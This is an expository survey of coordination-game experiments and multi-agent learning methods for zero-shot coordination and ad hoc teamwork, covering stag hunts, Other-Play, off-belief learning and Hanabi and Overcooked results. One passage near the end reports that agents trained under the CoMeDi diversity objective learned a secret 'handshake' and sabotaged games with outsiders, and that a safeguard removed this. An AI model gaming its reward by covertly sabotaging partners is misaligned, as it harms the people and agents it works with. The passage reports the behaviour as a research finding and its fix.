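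People do not choose the same equilibrium in every stag hunt. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments, in which each group played a single version of the game repeatedly. By the eighth round, the share choosing stag ranged from none to all, depending on the payoffs and the experiment. The share tended to be higher in games where a player could be less sure that the partner would choose stag and still do best by choosing it. Even so, groups facing the same strategic risk sometimes behaved very differently. A learner that always expected people to choose the best equilibrium, or always the safest, would often be wrong.

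### From stag hunts to a different game

Cooper and Van Huyck tested two groups that had learned to choose the best equilibrium in the shuffled stag hunts. Both quickly abandoned it in a minimum game, in which eight people choose numbers and the lowest choice limits what everyone earns. The study began with a five-dollar bet, which Cooper won. He expected a group to fall back to the safe choice in the new game, while Van Huyck thought it would keep cooperating.

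They realised that the bet had been a harsh test. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that any one player will cooperate can be only 21 per cent sure that seven will all do so (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The players might have learned the principle and still doubted that everyone else would apply it.

The main experiment used a more forgiving game. Each of eight players chose a number from 1 to 7 and tried to match a target, which was one of the other seven players' choices. Before each round, the players learned whether the target would be the lowest of these choices, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Each player earned 260 points if all eight chose 7, and 140 if all chose 1.

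Twelve groups played this game after the 75 stag hunts, and 14 played it without them. The groups with stag-hunt experience chose higher numbers, especially when the target was one of the lower choices, where aiming high is riskiest. Among the groups with that experience, those that had cooperated more in the stag hunts chose higher numbers. People's choices in the first stag hunt did not predict what they did later, which suggests that the groups had learned something and did not just contain more trusting people.

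No action in the stag hunt corresponds to the number 7, so the players cannot have transferred an action. Cooper and Van Huyck think the players transferred the principle of playing the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but are not sure the players thought of it as an equilibrium. The players may have learned a norm of aiming for the best joint result, whether or not it is stable. There is evidence that norms can carry over in this way. Peysakhovich and David Rand found that people who had experienced cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma later behaved more generously, even in a game that involves no coordination because one person decides how much money to give another.

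Each group also stayed together throughout, so its members knew the others had shared their experience. The results might be weaker among strangers. People seem to respond to how similar they are to each other. In an experiment reported in *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination* (Chierchia and Coricelli, 2015), people took more risks in stag hunts with partners whose personalities seemed similar to their own.

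People can also carry over too much from earlier play. In the groups without stag-hunt experience, the rule for the target changed every round. The previous round's result influenced players about as much when the rule had changed a lot as when it had changed a little. After 42 rounds, their choices were still about half a point from the target on average, compared with a twentieth of a point in groups where the rule stayed the same.

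These players seem to have carried over actions, and it cost them money. Cooper and Van Huyck suggest that a clear break between two games may prompt people to look for a general principle, whereas a series of constantly changing games encourages them to react mechanically. If so, the same people can carry over either principles or actions, depending on how the new game is presented.

In other experiments, good precedents often survived a move to a harder game. Cooper and Van Huyck's review describes Roberto Weber's finding that small groups which coordinated well continued to do so as they grew. Timothy Cason, Anya Savikhin and Roman Sheremeta found that good results in a median game carried over to a minimum game, but bad results in a minimum game did not carry over to a median game. A learner that treated every precedent alike would miss this difference.

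### When one payoff changes

Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, kept the labels the same and changed one payoff. Two players each chose X or Y. They earned 20 cents each if both chose X and 10 cents each if both chose Y. If they chose differently, the one who chose X got nothing and the other got *T* cents. The game is a stag hunt when *T* is 10 or 15, and a prisoner's dilemma when *T* is 25 or 30, because Y then pays more in any single round, whatever the partner does.

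The experiment had 14 groups of ten people, who met in random pairs. After each round, a die roll gave the current series a 5/6 chance of continuing. Because there might always be another round, everyone choosing X can be an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma. Each person cooperates by choosing X until a partner chooses Y, then chooses Y for good, so a single defection spreads through the group and eventually hurts the person who started it. Everyone choosing Y is also an equilibrium in both games, but a group that had learned to choose X in the stag hunt could have kept choosing it in the prisoner's dilemma.

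Each group played one game for about 30 rounds, then the other, then the first again. The table shows how often people chose X.

| Order of games (with *T*) | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (10), dilemma (30), stag hunt | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Stag hunt (15), dilemma (25), stag hunt | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| Dilemma (30), stag hunt (10), dilemma | 11% | 99% | 9% |
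| Dilemma (25), stag hunt (15), dilemma | 10% | 63% | 12% |

Good precedents never carried over from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma. Bad precedents carried over in only two groups, both of which played the versions with *T* at 15 and 25. In that stag hunt, X is the better choice only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to choose it, so the two groups may have chosen Y because of the risk rather than the precedent.

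People's beliefs changed as quickly as their actions. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, asked players before each new series how many of the other nine would choose X in the first round. After a stag hunt in which 99 per cent of choices had been X, players expected only 49 per cent of the others to choose X in the first round of the dilemma with *T* at 30. After a dilemma in which only 11 per cent of choices had been X, they expected 89 per cent to choose X in the stag hunt, and 90 per cent did.

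Nobody in these groups had yet seen anyone play the second game. The players revised their expectations because the payoffs had changed, as an equilibrium learner should. A clone or a modelling learner that relied on records from the first game would have got the second wrong. However, the change was easy to notice, because players had seen both payoff tables in advance, each in a different colour.

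The results also fit poorly with a simple version of equilibrium learning, in which a learner lists the equilibria of the repeated dilemma and uses precedent to choose among them. Such a learner would have expected X to continue. People apparently paid more attention to the temptation to choose Y in a single round than to the possibility of sustaining cooperation over many rounds. To predict people, an agent needs to know which equilibria they are likely to reach, as well as which exist.

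Cooperation sometimes carries over into a prisoner's dilemma. Duffy and Fehr cite an experiment by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer in which people who had coordinated well in a minimum game cooperated more in a later dilemma. The dilemma had seven options, like the minimum game, and lasted a fixed number of rounds.

### Which games are similar

Duffy and Fehr measured how similar two games are by the difference in *T*. By this measure, a game with *T* at 19 is closer to one with *T* at 21 than to one with *T* at 10. But the games with *T* at 10 and 19 are both stag hunts, where the best reply to X is X, whereas with *T* at 21 the best reply to X is Y.

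Fabrizio Germano proposed another approach, which compares games by their best responses. Two games are structurally similar if the best choice depends on the other player's behaviour in much the same way in both. Duffy and Fehr preferred their own measure because both of their repeated games had the same two main equilibria. However, behaviour changed sharply when *T* crossed 20, which suggests that the players were sensitive to the best responses in a single round. In an experiment that Duffy and Fehr cite, Friederike Mengel and Emanuela Sciubba also found that what people learn in one game affects how they play structurally similar ones.

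An equilibrium learner has an advantage here because it already computes best responses, so it can recognise a stag hunt with new labels and numbers. A clone that compares games by their appearance is likely to group the wrong ones together. However, structural similarity does not indicate whether two people will see the same analogy between the games. In the matching game, swapping the labels "left" and "right" leaves the best responses unchanged, but which label goes with which side of the road matters a great deal to a driver.

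### Advice from earlier players

People can avoid some of this ambiguity by telling newcomers what to do. In a 2003 study, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher had successive generations of players play a game with two equilibria, one better for each player. After a number of rounds, each player handed over to a successor, who could receive advice from the player they replaced, see the history of earlier play, or both.

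Advice did far more than a record of past play to establish a convention. The players were joining an existing game, so the experiment does not show whether advice helps people coordinate in a new one, but it does show that people may fail to coordinate even when they can see what their predecessors did. Newcomers who see only a record of play have to work out which pattern to continue and whether their partners have noticed the same one. Advice can tell them the pattern directly, though they still have to judge whether the other player has received compatible advice and will follow it.

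## Coordinating with strangers when no convention is given

A record of past play, advice or a meaningful label can settle which of several equilibria a group will use. Without any of these, an agent has only the game's rules and payoffs. Zero-shot coordination is the task of designing a training method that selects an equilibrium without data, so that agents trained independently with it cooperate when they first meet.

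*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task with the example of several firms whose self-driving cars will meet in unfamiliar traffic. The firms can agree on a learning method beforehand, but they cannot train their cars together or agree on the resulting policies. Each firm can assume that the others have also prepared their cars to meet strangers, whereas an agent in ad hoc teamwork cannot assume this about its teammates.

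### The lever game

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. They have no reason to prefer any lever, so they match one time in ten.

Now suppose one of the levers is worth only 0.9. The nine better levers are interchangeable, so two players who choose among them at random match one time in nine and average about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is unique, so both players can pick it out. If they both pull it, they score 0.9 every time.

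The players are in equilibrium whenever they both pull the same lever, and matching on the 0.9 lever gives the lowest score of the ten equilibria. Self-play therefore settles on one of the other nine levers, scoring 1 in training but about 0.11 in cross-play. Level-*k* reasoning also fails, because against a partner who chooses at random, each of the nine levers has an expected score of 0.1 and the 0.9 lever has 0.09. A level-1 player therefore picks one of the nine, as do players at every higher level.

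The odd lever is the right choice only if the partner reasons the same way. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent that will play with a population of self-play agents should choose at random among the other nine levers, because none of those partners will pull the odd one.

### Averaging over relabellings

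Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, builds this reasoning into training. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of the actions, observations and states that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine better levers is a symmetry. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest *J*, while Other-Play looks for the pair that maximises

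> the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, the training program shuffles the labels separately for each agent at the start of every game. A habit such as "pull lever 3" then sends the two agents to different levers, so training does not reward it.

Treutlein and colleagues describe two robots on a collision course, each of which can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. A payoff table in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) fits this case. Each cell gives the score that both robots receive.

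| | Left | Right | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Slow down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play finds a policy where both players swerve left or both swerve right, which scores 2. Swapping left and right is a symmetry of the game, so under Other-Play a policy of swerving left scores 2 half the time and −2 half the time, an average of 0. Slowing down scores 1 whether or not left and right are swapped, so Other-Play selects it.

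In the matching game, drivers cannot choose to slow down. Every policy then has an Other-Play score of ½, the same as tossing a coin. No method that ignores labels can improve on this, so the agents need an additional signal. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses shared attention, on the grounds that removing arbitrary conventions does not determine which of several symmetric options agents should coordinate on.

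Hu and colleagues argue that the firms should all adopt Other-Play. A learning method that has no access to labels is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy, so each firm is in effect choosing an even mixture of all the versions. Other-Play picks the mixture with the highest score. If one firm uses it, the other cannot do better by using something else. The agents need not represent any of this, because the designer's list of symmetries already contains the knowledge that several equilibria exist.

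In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training. Scores in cross-play, where separately trained agents are paired, rose from 2.5 to 15.3 for one kind of agent, and from 17.7 to 22.1 for another that also learned to predict which cards were playable. Scores with training partners stayed at about 24 for both kinds.

Shuffling the colours does not remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code treats all colours alike, so it survives the shuffling, but a new partner would have no way to guess it.

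Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, including points earned before losing all their lives. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two agents and a small number of games.

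### When several solutions respect the symmetries

The argument for Other-Play assumes that a single policy has the highest score. Treutlein and colleagues show that several policies can tie for the highest score and still be incompatible. To formalise the absence of shared labels, they define a label-free coordination game, in which each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly shuffled labels. Each designer trains a team on that copy and contributes one agent to the original game, and all the designers share the resulting score.

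Their main example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. With no labels to guide them, they have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

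Two players who both repeat after a match average 0 in the first round and ½ in the second, for a total of ½, and two players who both switch do equally well. But if one repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and their average total is −½. Other-Play gives the two policies the same score, and in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate runs learned each policy about equally often. This is the Projection problem that Goyal and Janssen described, with learning algorithms instead of people.

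Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this may explain why the first version of Other-Play still lost more than 8 points in Hanabi when agents from different runs played together. They fix the problem by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, then scores them with a function that every designer shares. The function is a neural network with fixed random weights that assigns a number to each possible history of play. The designer keeps the policy whose histories have the highest average. Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal in the label-free game, and that it is an equilibrium for all designers to use it.

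They find this solution unsatisfactory because the shared network is an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was meant to work without such conventions. Some tie-breaking rules are more natural, such as a preference for simple policies, which would favour repeating a successful choice over switching.

Sometimes there is no natural rule. In another of their games, the players differ only in that one has an extra task in the final round. The best label-free policy uses this difference to decide who should change levers after a mismatch, but nothing about the task makes either player the obvious choice. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again, even though this scores lower by the formal standard.

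They propose letting designers share high-level ideas, but not code, parameters or random seeds. This fits the original aim better, but they concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. A formal definition of zero-shot coordination therefore has to specify which shared assumptions count as arbitrary.

### Reading past actions literally

Many conventions give actions a meaning that the rules do not. If a Hanabi partner points out a green card, the rules guarantee only that the card is green. If the players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means that the card is playable. Off-belief learning controls how much of this extra meaning an agent reads into its partner's actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent on two different assumptions about its partner:

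- A fixed policy, π₀, produced all the past actions.
- Everyone will follow the policy that the agent is now learning, π₁, from this point on.

At level 1, π₀ chooses at random, so it is equally likely to give any hint whatever cards it sees. Its choice of hint therefore reveals nothing beyond the hint's literal content. The agent still expects its partner to act sensibly on information in future, so it learns to give useful hints.

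Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one −10. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game with a score of 1. Bob can decline to guess, for a score of 0.5.

Self-play agents learn to use the lamp, but about half use "on" for the cat and the rest use it for the dog. Pairs from different runs therefore score either 10 or −10. An off-belief agent at level 1 treats the lamp as meaningless, so Alice removes the barrier and the pair reliably scores 5. An ordinary level-1 reasoner would end the game, because it expects Bob to act randomly even after he sees the animal.

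The method gives each action *a*, after the observations and actions *h* that the player has seen, a probability proportional to

> e^(*Q*(*a*, *h*)/*T*),

where *Q* is the expected score under the two assumptions and *T* is a small positive number. Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ and *T* lead to exactly one policy if players take turns. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on fixed beliefs about the past. Once those probabilities are set, the turn before has a unique solution too, and so on back to the start. Ordinary self-play lacks this property because the meaning of past actions changes as the partner learns.

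Higher levels repeat the procedure with the previous level's policy as π₀. A level-2 agent assumes that a level-1 player took the past actions. If its partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner has probably seen a reason to avoid it.

Even level 1 is not perfectly literal in practice. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that a level-1 agent's partner is a trained level-1 player, whose hints are less random than the agent assumes. It also notes that no theorem guarantees that interpretation increases with each level. Measurements do show an increase. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report that the cards level-1 agents play fail 1.57 percentage points less often than literal information predicts, compared with 21.68 points at level 5.

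The table gives Hu and colleagues' average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column is for games with a behavioural clone of human players.

| Method | With training partner | With other runs | With human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
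| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 with hardly any conventions, so a team can play much of Hanabi on literal information. Level 2 does better with every partner that Hu and colleagues tested. Interpretation beyond level 2 helps with some partners and hurts with others. Between levels 2 and 4, the average score rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with agents that mainly hint colours, but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with agents that mainly hint ranks.

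Off-belief learning also depends on players moving in turn. In the matching game, where both choose at once, it is the same as self-play and can settle on either side. To fix this, Hu and colleagues have one player move first and hide that move until the other has chosen. The second driver then assumes that the first chose at random, so both sides look equally good. The only solution is for both drivers to choose a side at random with equal odds. This equilibrium is unique, but the drivers match only half the time.

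### Training with more randomness

Forkel and colleagues found that a standard self-play method can produce compatible agents if training rewards enough randomness. Such methods often include a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The bonus is α times −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each action. When training settles, each action's probability is proportional to e^(*Q*/α), where *Q* is the action's expected score.

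This is the quantal response formula with η equal to 1/α, so when α is ½ or more, the only equilibrium in the matching game is for each player to choose either option with equal probability. This removes the arbitrary conventions, which is the aim in zero-shot coordination.

The robot example shows why this can help. A robot that meets a nearly random partner averages about ⅓ if it swerves either way and 1 if it slows down. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, the agents switched from swerving to slowing down once α passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. The designer can then remove the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

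Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this general kind has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries, so the designer no longer has to list them. The theorem covers an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every history and follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version also covered learning in discrete steps from noisy estimates, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in its proof.

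Still, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 in Hanabi greatly improved cross-play, meaning play with agents from other runs. The average two-player cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the average with training partners barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The method also takes less computing time. One two-player run took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

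High entropy fails when a good solution requires players to rely on each other. Forkel and colleagues use a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice loses 8 points if she shows Bob the animal. Showing it is still the best solution that treats both lamp signals alike, because it scores 10 − 8 = 2 and ending the game scores 1. But with enough randomness to remove the lamp codes, Bob guesses wrongly too often for showing him the animal to be worthwhile, so Alice ends the game. With less randomness, the agents go back to using lamp codes.

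The lever game is another failure. At any α high enough to leave a single solution, each of the nine better levers is more probable than the odd one, so agents that take their most probable action each pick one of the nine and average 0.11. Off-belief learning gives the same result if the players move in sequence and *T* is close to zero. Both methods start from a random partner, with whom the odd lever is the worst choice. Other-Play finds the odd lever by scoring a policy on how well it works with a relabelled copy of itself.

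Near-perfect agreement in Hanabi does not carry over to every game. In Yokai, a newer cooperative card game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only by adding so much randomness that the agents could no longer learn to play well. Chirra and colleagues list scores for a nine-card version in which players remember every card perfectly. High-entropy agents averaged 7.5 with their training partners and 4.1 with agents from other runs, compared with 6.6 and 4.8 for Other-Play and 4.5 and 2.8 for off-belief learning.

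### Unfamiliar kitchens

Agents can also fail with new partners because their training experience was too narrow, even when no convention is needed. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) gives the example of a game in which Alice again sees a cat or a dog. She presses one of several buttons, which lights one of its two bulbs. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, so Bob can always guess correctly. But if his training partner always pressed the same button, he has seen only two of the bulbs and may guess wrongly when another lights up.

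Gessler and colleagues tested whether the same problem explained failures in the original Overcooked. They collected situations that arose when agents from different runs played together, then started further self-play from them. The agents still never trained with partners from other runs. In one kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140, and in another it rose from 138 to 193, within 8 points of the self-play score. Much of the apparent conflict between conventions was therefore due to the agents' lack of practice in these situations. Better scores in the original Overcooked are also weak evidence that agents trained with a method have learned to coordinate.

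They designed OvercookedV2 to make coordination matter more. Its new kitchens come in three types, each with two layouts. In all of them, one cook can see which recipe to make and the other cannot:

- In grounded coordination, the informed cook can pay a small cost to press a button that reveals the recipe.
- In test-time protocol formation, there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct.
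- In demo cook, the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that its partner uses.

For Other-Play, Gessler and colleagues shuffled the ingredients a recipe could contain. The table shows average scores, which can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| Kitchen | Self-play: other runs | Other-Play: training partner | Other-Play: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 122 | 4 |
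| Grounded, ring | −12 | 121 | −9 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | 121 | −3 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | 175 | −11 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 149 | 47 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 162 | 62 |

Other-Play helped in every kitchen, but its agents still scored far lower in cross-play than in self-play. Wider practice alone did not solve these kitchens either, although it raised the cross-play score in the simple demo kitchen to 112, compared with 47 for Other-Play. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to use the reveal button well, but did not test this.

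The test-time kitchens are hard because there is no reliable way to reveal the recipe in advance, so any fixed code for it is arbitrary. The cooks have to try a signal, see whether the delivery succeeds and build a code from the results, so a policy that cannot adapt during the game will fail. Programs written by recent language models do much better in these kitchens.

Another approach prepares an agent for many conventions instead of steering every training run towards the same one. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a task in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with partners from their own run but only 77 with agents from other runs.

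Kang and colleagues trained each agent with partners that lost points for entering certain squares, so the partners learned different routes. The cross-play score rose to 957. Fictitious co-play, an older method that trains an agent with a range of self-play partners, reached only 236. Variety among partners therefore helps only if it covers the conventions that strangers might use. The agents could see each other throughout, which makes it easier to adjust to a partner's choice than in a game with hidden information.

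### Agreement within a method and agreement with people

Nearly all these studies measure success by inter-seed cross-play, so both agents in a pair come from the same training program. Real developers would write their own programs, and small differences between them might matter. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this with Other-Play in Yokai (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026). They made 22 versions of the training program, varying details such as network type, network depth and learning rate schedule, and ran each version eight times. They excluded half of the versions because those agents played badly even with their training partners.

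Agents from the other 11 versions averaged 4.89 when paired with other runs of the same version and 4.85 when paired with runs of different versions. This is encouraging for Other-Play, because the agents were compatible without exact copies of the program. It also supports using inter-seed cross-play to test the problem Hu and colleagues first posed, in which all the designers use the same method. But the study covers one method in one game, and it did not pair the agents with people or with agents trained with other methods.

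Results are much worse with a different kind of Hanabi partner. Many serious players learn conventions published by a community called H-Group. Chirra and colleagues paired existing agents with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the first level of these conventions, and with bots trained on records of human games.

| Method | With training partner | With other runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
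|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, low entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

Will-Hanabi averages 21.05 when playing with a copy of itself, so it is a competent player. The low averages are probably due to many games in which the team lost all its lives and scored 0.

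High entropy raised the score between agents from different training runs (inter-seed cross-play) by almost 9 points, but it made little difference with Will-Hanabi and did not improve scores with the human-trained bots. The level-6 off-belief agents scored slightly higher with each other than the level-4 agents did, but almost 5 points lower with the human-trained bots. The level-6 agents also used a different learning algorithm, so the extra levels may not be the cause. Among methods that already score about 24 in inter-seed cross-play, a higher score is a poor guide to how well they will do with people.

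Inter-seed cross-play measures whether a method reaches the same solution every time, which need not be the solution that people use. A program that always drives on the left agrees perfectly with every copy of itself but scores 0 among people who keep right. Chirra and colleagues therefore describe a high inter-seed score as necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination. In Hu and colleagues' earlier board game club experiment, the self-play agent averaged 20.99 with other runs of its own method but only 9.15 with people.

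The methods also exclude many human conventions by design. People who keep right do not treat left and right alike, and people who meet on 25 December use a label that Other-Play would ignore. A symmetry-respecting agent can still do adequately if the game has a safe option. Among people who always swerve right, a robot that slows down avoids a crash, though it scores 1 instead of 2.

Hanabi has no obvious equivalent of slowing down, because a partner who follows conventions will read meaning into an agent's hints even when the agent intended none. If the convention is to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the partner will play a green card that the agent pointed out for some other reason. The agent will also miss what the partner means by its hints. Fukushima and Puphal found that human players occasionally use a hint about one card to tell a partner to play another, a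 convention that no level of off-belief learning picked up.

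## Working out a new partner's convention during play

Most encounters last longer than one move, and a partner's early actions are evidence of the convention it follows. An agent that can use this evidence does not have to guess the convention correctly at the start. It can also cooperate with partners designed without knowledge of its training method.

### One agent among strangers

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged researchers to build an agent that can cooperate with new partners without agreeing on a plan first. They give the example of a cyclist who is badly hurt in a fall in a park abroad. Several passers-by rush to help. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should look for a doctor, but the helpers do not all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. They all want the same outcome but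 have had no chance to plan together.

Working out a new partner's convention during play is a problem of ad hoc teamwork. Stone and colleagues propose a way to compare two agents at it. They draw a task and a team that can do it competently, remove one member at random, and have each agent take the empty place in turn. The better teammate is the agent with the higher total score over many draws.

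The designer controls one agent and cannot change its teammates, whereas in zero-shot coordination all the designers can adopt the same training method. The odd lever that works for a group of Other-Play agents is therefore useless to an agent whose teammates learned by self-play.

If a teammate's strategy is fixed, the agent should learn it and play a best response. Stone and colleagues compare a complete ad hoc agent to a toolbox, with a tool for each class of teammate and a method for identifying the class. The agent can use the toolbox without knowing why teammates behave as they do or whether their behaviour is an equilibrium.

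### Updating on a partner's first move

Suppose an agent will meet the same person many times in a narrow corridor, and each meeting is a round of the matching game. From experience elsewhere, the agent assigns a 60 per cent probability to this person's convention being to keep left and 40 per cent to its being to keep right. It also expects the person to take the wrong side by mistake one time in ten.

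Before the first meeting, the chance that the person will go left is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the agent's best response is to go left. The person goes right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that their convention is to keep right is now

> (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

The chance that the partner will go right next time is about 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 ≈ 0.79, so one observation has reversed the agent's best response.

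The calculation works only if the person's real convention is among the candidates. Suppose the person alternates, starting on the right. The agent goes left at the first meeting, sees the person go right, and so goes right at the second, when the person goes left. The two observations cancel out, which returns the agent to its original probabilities, so it goes left at the third meeting while the person goes right. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and the agent scores 0 at every meeting. If it had given alternation a prior probability of 1 per cent, it would have matched the person from the fifth meeting onwards.

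This agent is a modelling learner, because its candidates are predictions about a partner and need not be equilibria. An equilibrium learner could work out its candidates from the game itself. They would include alternation even if the learner had never met anyone who alternates, but they would also include a vast number of other patterns, so the learner would still need a sensible prior over them.

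### Training against a population

Most recent methods get their candidates from a population of training partners. The designer trains a varied set of partners, then trains the agent to maximise

> the average of *J*(π, π′) over all partners π′ in the population,

where π is the agent's policy, π′ is a partner's and *J* is again their expected score. The agent usually has a network with memory, so its actions can depend on what the partner has done so far. It does not calculate probabilities explicitly, but it earns more if it can tell its partners apart and respond to each.

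Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a standard version. Its training partners come from separate self-play runs and include copies saved earlier in each run, which stand in for less skilled players.

Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, measured how an agent performs when its training partners leave out some conventions. Their game has ten equally good levers and two rounds, and players see each other's first choice before the second. They trained an agent with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever. The agent scored 1.2 with these partners because it had a one-in-five chance of matching in the first round and always matched in the second.

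They then tested it with ten partners, one for each lever, and its score fell to 0.6. It saw which lever each of the five unfamiliar partners had pulled, but failed to pull the same one. It had learned how to respond to five particular partners, but not the general rule of copying whatever the partner did.

Hammond and colleagues' remedy, symmetry-breaking augmentation, uses the same list of relabellings as Other-Play but for the opposite purpose, which is to expose the agent to many arbitrary conventions so that it learns to adapt. In each training game, the program relabels what the agent sees and does, so a partner that always pulls lever 3 can appear to pull any of the ten. The augmented agent scored 1.1 with both the training and the test partners, the highest expected score possible without knowing the partner's lever in advance.

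Relabelling an equilibrium according to a game's symmetries always gives another equilibrium of the same game. The designer's list of symmetries therefore supplies some of the knowledge that an equilibrium learner would have to work out, and the agent only practises with the relabelled equilibria.

Hammond and colleagues shuffled the card colours in Hanabi. This raised the average score with unfamiliar self-play agents from 13.09 to 15.40 after training with six self-play partners, and from 8.15 to 9.12 after training with only one. One partner with shuffled colours was therefore much less useful than six without shuffling, probably because many Hanabi conventions differ in more than what each colour means.

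Augmentation can also make agents play worse with some partners. Colour hints are risky with partners that attach arbitrary meanings to colours, so the augmented agents learned to give fewer of them. Off-belief agents, however, rely on explicit colour information for about 65 per cent of the cards they play. When Hammond and colleagues paired some of the augmented agents with off-belief agents, the augmented agents scored worse than agents trained without augmentation.

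### Finding partners that really differ

Shuffling labels requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. Another approach is to search for partners that are as different as possible, but agents can differ in ways that do not matter. For example, two Overcooked teams might divide the work identically and differ only in their routes to the onions.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, use cross-play to measure how much two teams' conventions differ. If a player from one team can join the other without lowering the score, their conventions are compatible. The paper's method, CoMeDi, trains one team at a time. It rewards each new team for scoring well together and penalises it if its players score well with the most compatible earlier team.

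On its own, this encourages cheating. A team can learn a "handshake", such as leaving a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. If the partner doesn't pick up the plate, the player treats it as an outsider and sabotages the game. The two teams then appear to have incompatible conventions, although they would otherwise play the same way.

To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some games from positions that a mixture of teammates and outsiders has produced, and rewards normal cooperation from there. A player can then no longer tell from a missed handshake whether sabotage will be rewarded. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game where two players move along a beam and try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the beam ends the game with a large penalty. In games with outsiders, a player stepped off in 16 per cent of games without the safeguard and in none with it.

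Sarkar and colleagues then used self-play and behavioural cloning to train an agent on eight Overcooked conventions, and had 25 people play with it in a ring-shaped kitchen. Teams averaged 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with a version without the safeguard, 2.08 with a plain self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner.

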